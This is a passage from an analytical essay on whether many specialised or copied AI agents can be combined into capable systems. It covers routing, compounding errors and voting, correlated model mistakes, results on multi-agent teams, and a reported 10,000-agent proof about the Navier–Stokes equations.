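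A composite system could copy Barrett's arrangement by having each of the Go designer's ten thousand products inspect every request and flag the ones it recognised. But a program for reading adults' chest X-rays may wrongly accept a newborn's, so all ten thousand programs would need to detect requests outside their competence. Requests would also have to arrive in a suitable form, and a question about a hot festival doesn't fit any of the four services that could help.

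Even if Barrett's reply fails, Fodor's argument shows only that the part that does the routing must deal with every subject, and it needn't be good at any of them. A hospital receptionist can send each patient to the right department without being able to treat anyone. So a composite system may need one member with a wide range, though not much depth. That counts against the idea that every member could be narrow, but the whole could still be much more capable than its members. Developers now usually give the routing to a language model, which also has considerable depth.

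### How errors build up

Routing each step correctly isn't enough if the steps themselves sometimes fail. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step depends on the one before, and each goes right 99% of the time. The chance that they all go right is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

Voting can help. Let three AIs attempt each step independently, and use the answer that at least two of them give. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three are right is:

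p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is 0.99, this is 0.9997, so a chain of 100 steps succeeds 97% of the time. Tripling the work cuts the chain's failure rate from 63% to 3%.

Shared errors can remove the whole gain. If the three AIs always make the same mistakes, voting corrects nothing, and the chain still succeeds 37% of the time. Partly shared errors also reduce the gain. Suppose each AI is still right 99% of the time, but all three go wrong together on one step in 400. The chain then succeeds 77% of the time, and adding more voters with the same weakness could never raise that above 78%.

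A good test can provide much of the same reliability with fewer resources. If a program catches nine out of ten wrong results, never rejects a right one, and has the AI repeat any step that fails, the chain succeeds 90% of the time, and only about one step in a hundred needs a second attempt. This is one reason AI has advanced quickly in programming, where running the code exposes many mistakes.

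### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to complete a far longer chain. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. The best language models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks when they tried to write out a whole solution.

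Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, a new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. The agent received a strategy for the puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new positions, which the system passed to the next agent. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

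If each agent handles one step, a simplified formula for the chance of completing s steps is:

P = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)^(−s)

Here p is the chance that one answer is right, and k is the lead that an answer needs to win. The formula assumes that the right answer competes with only one wrong answer. If p is 0.999, roughly the accuracy of the model's shorter answers, the system would finish the puzzle about 35% of the time with a lead of two and 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. Each vote added to the required lead would allow a chain about a thousand times longer with the same reliability.

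This requires small steps. If each agent had to write out 10,000 moves at once, only about one attempt in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would rarely have two correct answers to compare. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that the job would then be more than ten thousand times as expensive.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true. When the model answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), because these usually meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Without this rule, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

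The experiment shows that weak parts can do a very long task reliably when the task divides into tiny steps with definite answers. It tests only execution, because the researchers put the strategy in every prompt. A short conventional program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from a version whose agents divide the task themselves, but so far only for multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

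Where a task can be divided this way, the division avoids the safety half of Ngo's trade-off, because an agent that sees only one move of a puzzle has little opportunity to do harm and other agents can check its work. But devising the strategy took most of the understanding, and a person or an AI has to supply an equivalent strategy for each new task.

### Mistakes that repeat

Voting should work less well on tasks where an AI makes the same mistake every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would succeed in four tries.

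| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

The last column matters most for combining AIs, because a part that works 96% of the time can be a serious weakness in a long process. Small differences in accuracy on a single try also become large when every try has to succeed, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29 points behind.

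The other columns show how much voting could help. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 tries at a question right about 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Voting could correct almost none of these errors. Even a perfect judge that picked the best of four tries would raise its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. In a chain of 100 steps like these questions, GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed about 11% of the time by itself and 12% with the perfect judge. A weaker model, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, makes more random errors, so it has more to gain from repeated tries.

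Asking models from different companies helps less when they tend to fail the same questions. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but rarely failed the other three. In families that at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question.

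These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. They also found that failing one question only weakly predicts failing related questions. So a system might get more independent votes by varying the wording or the picture than by repeating the same request. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts for the same reason.

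Visual mistakes make up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and a program that a designer had trained only to count overlapping objects might not make them. But 15 models that agreed on a wrong number would outvote it. To prevent this, the system would have to identify the question as a counting question and choose the specialised program's answer over the majority's, which is another instance of Fodor's problem.

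### When teams help and when they hurt

Parts of a composite system also have to divide work and share what they find. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teamwork helps enough to justify this extra effort. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine language models, in 260 combinations. In the first kind of team, members worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. In the second, they debated as equals. The third had a coordinator, and the fourth had both a coordinator and direct exchanges between members. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, so each member could do less than an agent working alone.

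| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

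The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best team raised the financial analysis score from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%. Adding agents therefore does not generally improve a system, and the differences between tasks are more informative than the average.

In financial analysis, one agent studied news and regulation, another read a company's filings, and another assessed its operations. They could work at the same time, and the coordinator needed only their conclusions. A single agent with the same budget had to do these tasks one after another and explored each less thoroughly.

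To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent looks up the recipe and places six blocks. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was really necessary. The agents used much of their budget explaining things to each other, and each message left out part of what its sender knew.

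Kim and colleagues also estimate that using a team tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, since there is less left to gain. This is only a rough guide. On the office tasks, the single agent was well above that level, and one kind of team still helped. In the terminal, the single agent was well below it, and the team with a coordinator did much worse than the agent alone. The statistical model behind the estimate explains about 37% of the variation in new results, and a much simpler version that ignores how the agents communicate explains 36%. The full model is better at choosing between arrangements, and it picked the best one in 87% of the cases that were not used to fit it.

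The models in this study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. A stronger model passes the 45% mark on more tasks, so a team would add less on these benchmarks. However, people will also give stronger models harder work.

Larger teams also have drawbacks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications together, the total number of tokens they used kept rising as the team grew, although the number per agent was lowest with about eight agents. This doesn't show that eight agents produce the best software.

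Kim and colleagues tested only teams of general language models, so their results are an imperfect guide to specialised AIs. A general agent can do the whole job alone if the overhead of teamwork is too high, but narrow systems such as an X-ray reader and a translator incur that overhead on every task that needs more than one of them. This supports Ngo's claim that weak services would have trouble competing with a unified agent, at least on tasks like the one in Minecraft.

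### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. They proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a fluid pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that all the agents ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They had a proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to put it into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

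A group more than a thousand times larger than the ones that built web applications was evidently still useful. One reason may be that the agents didn't talk much. They produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for about every 48,000 tokens, the length of a short book. This suggests that they did most of their thinking alone. OpenAI also didn't limit them to the budget of a single agent. Its researcher Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of the computing at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

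The arithmetic of a search is also the reverse of the arithmetic of a chain. If a hundred groups try different approaches, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A search succeeds if any one attempt does, as long as someone can recognise the success, whereas a chain of tasks fails if any task fails. Mathematics suits this kind of search because Lean can check a proof line by line, though people still have to confirm that the statement it checked is the one they meant to prove. Shared errors are a problem here too, because a hundred groups with the same blind spot would all miss the same idea. OpenAI encouraged the groups to explore different approaches.

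OpenAI's staff did some of the combining themselves. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents, asking some to prove that fluids always behave smoothly and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

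The agents also had a good starting point. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's strategy of stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows to produce one that breaks down. The agents still had to do this with a smooth outside force.

The result is strong evidence that a large collection of AIs can solve a very hard problem, but weak evidence about collections of specialised AIs, because every member was a copy of the same broadly capable model. In terms of Ngo's trade-off, OpenAI chose powerful members and relied on monitoring and isolation to keep them safe. OpenAI also did not report what one agent, or a hundred, could have done with the same amount of computing, so it is unclear how much of the success came from combining the agents rather than from the new model. A better test for specialised AIs would use members each limited to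 a different technique, such as estimating pressures or checking algebra.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

How hard it is to combine specialised AIs depends on how much information the AI doing one part of a task needs about the other parts, and on what happens when a part goes wrong.

| Task | What one part needs from the others | What a single error does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the museum's beetle labels | Almost nothing | Spoils one entry |
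| Analysing a company | A summary of each line of enquiry | Weakens the conclusion |
| Tower of Hanoi | The exact positions of the disks | Ruins everything that follows, unless a vote catches it |
| Searching for a proof | An occasional useful idea | Wastes one attempt, if a checker catches it |
| Making a wall in Minecraft | Nearly everything the others know | Can leave the materials in the wrong place |
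| Writing about someone's ideas | An overall impression that keeps changing | Can distort the whole argument |

We can therefore learn little from the number of steps alone. The museum has 400,000 labels, far more than the 100 steps in the failing chain, but the labels don't depend on each other. A label reader that is right 99% of the time gets about 4,000 labels wrong and the rest right. If three such readers worked independently and the majority decided, only about 120 labels would be wrong.

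Handovers matter more. A disk's position can be written in a few characters without omitting anything the next agent needs, but a description of Ngo's impression of Drexler's ideas might fill many pages and still omit something important. Tasks that depend on knowledge this hard to write down are common in ordinary professional work. For example, a doctor who has treated a family for twenty years can write good notes for a colleague but can't include everything they know about the family.

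There is no absolute limit to what simple parts can do together. A computer performs every task, including running a neural network, with enormous numbers of switches, none of which understands anything. Meyerson and colleagues similarly note that every language model already breaks down into primitive operations. But nobody designs a translation program by deciding what each switch should do. The practical question for a composite system is whether its task divides into parts that people can build and test separately, then connect with reasonable effort.

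When a task has been divided badly, an AI designer can instead build a single product for the whole task, such as one network that processes both the sound and the pictures of a film. Ngo gives a reason to expect this to happen often. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so services for different jobs would probably need many of the same abilities, and building those once would take less work. A designer that kept replacing awkward combinations with single products would gradually turn its collection of specialised AIs into a few broad ones.
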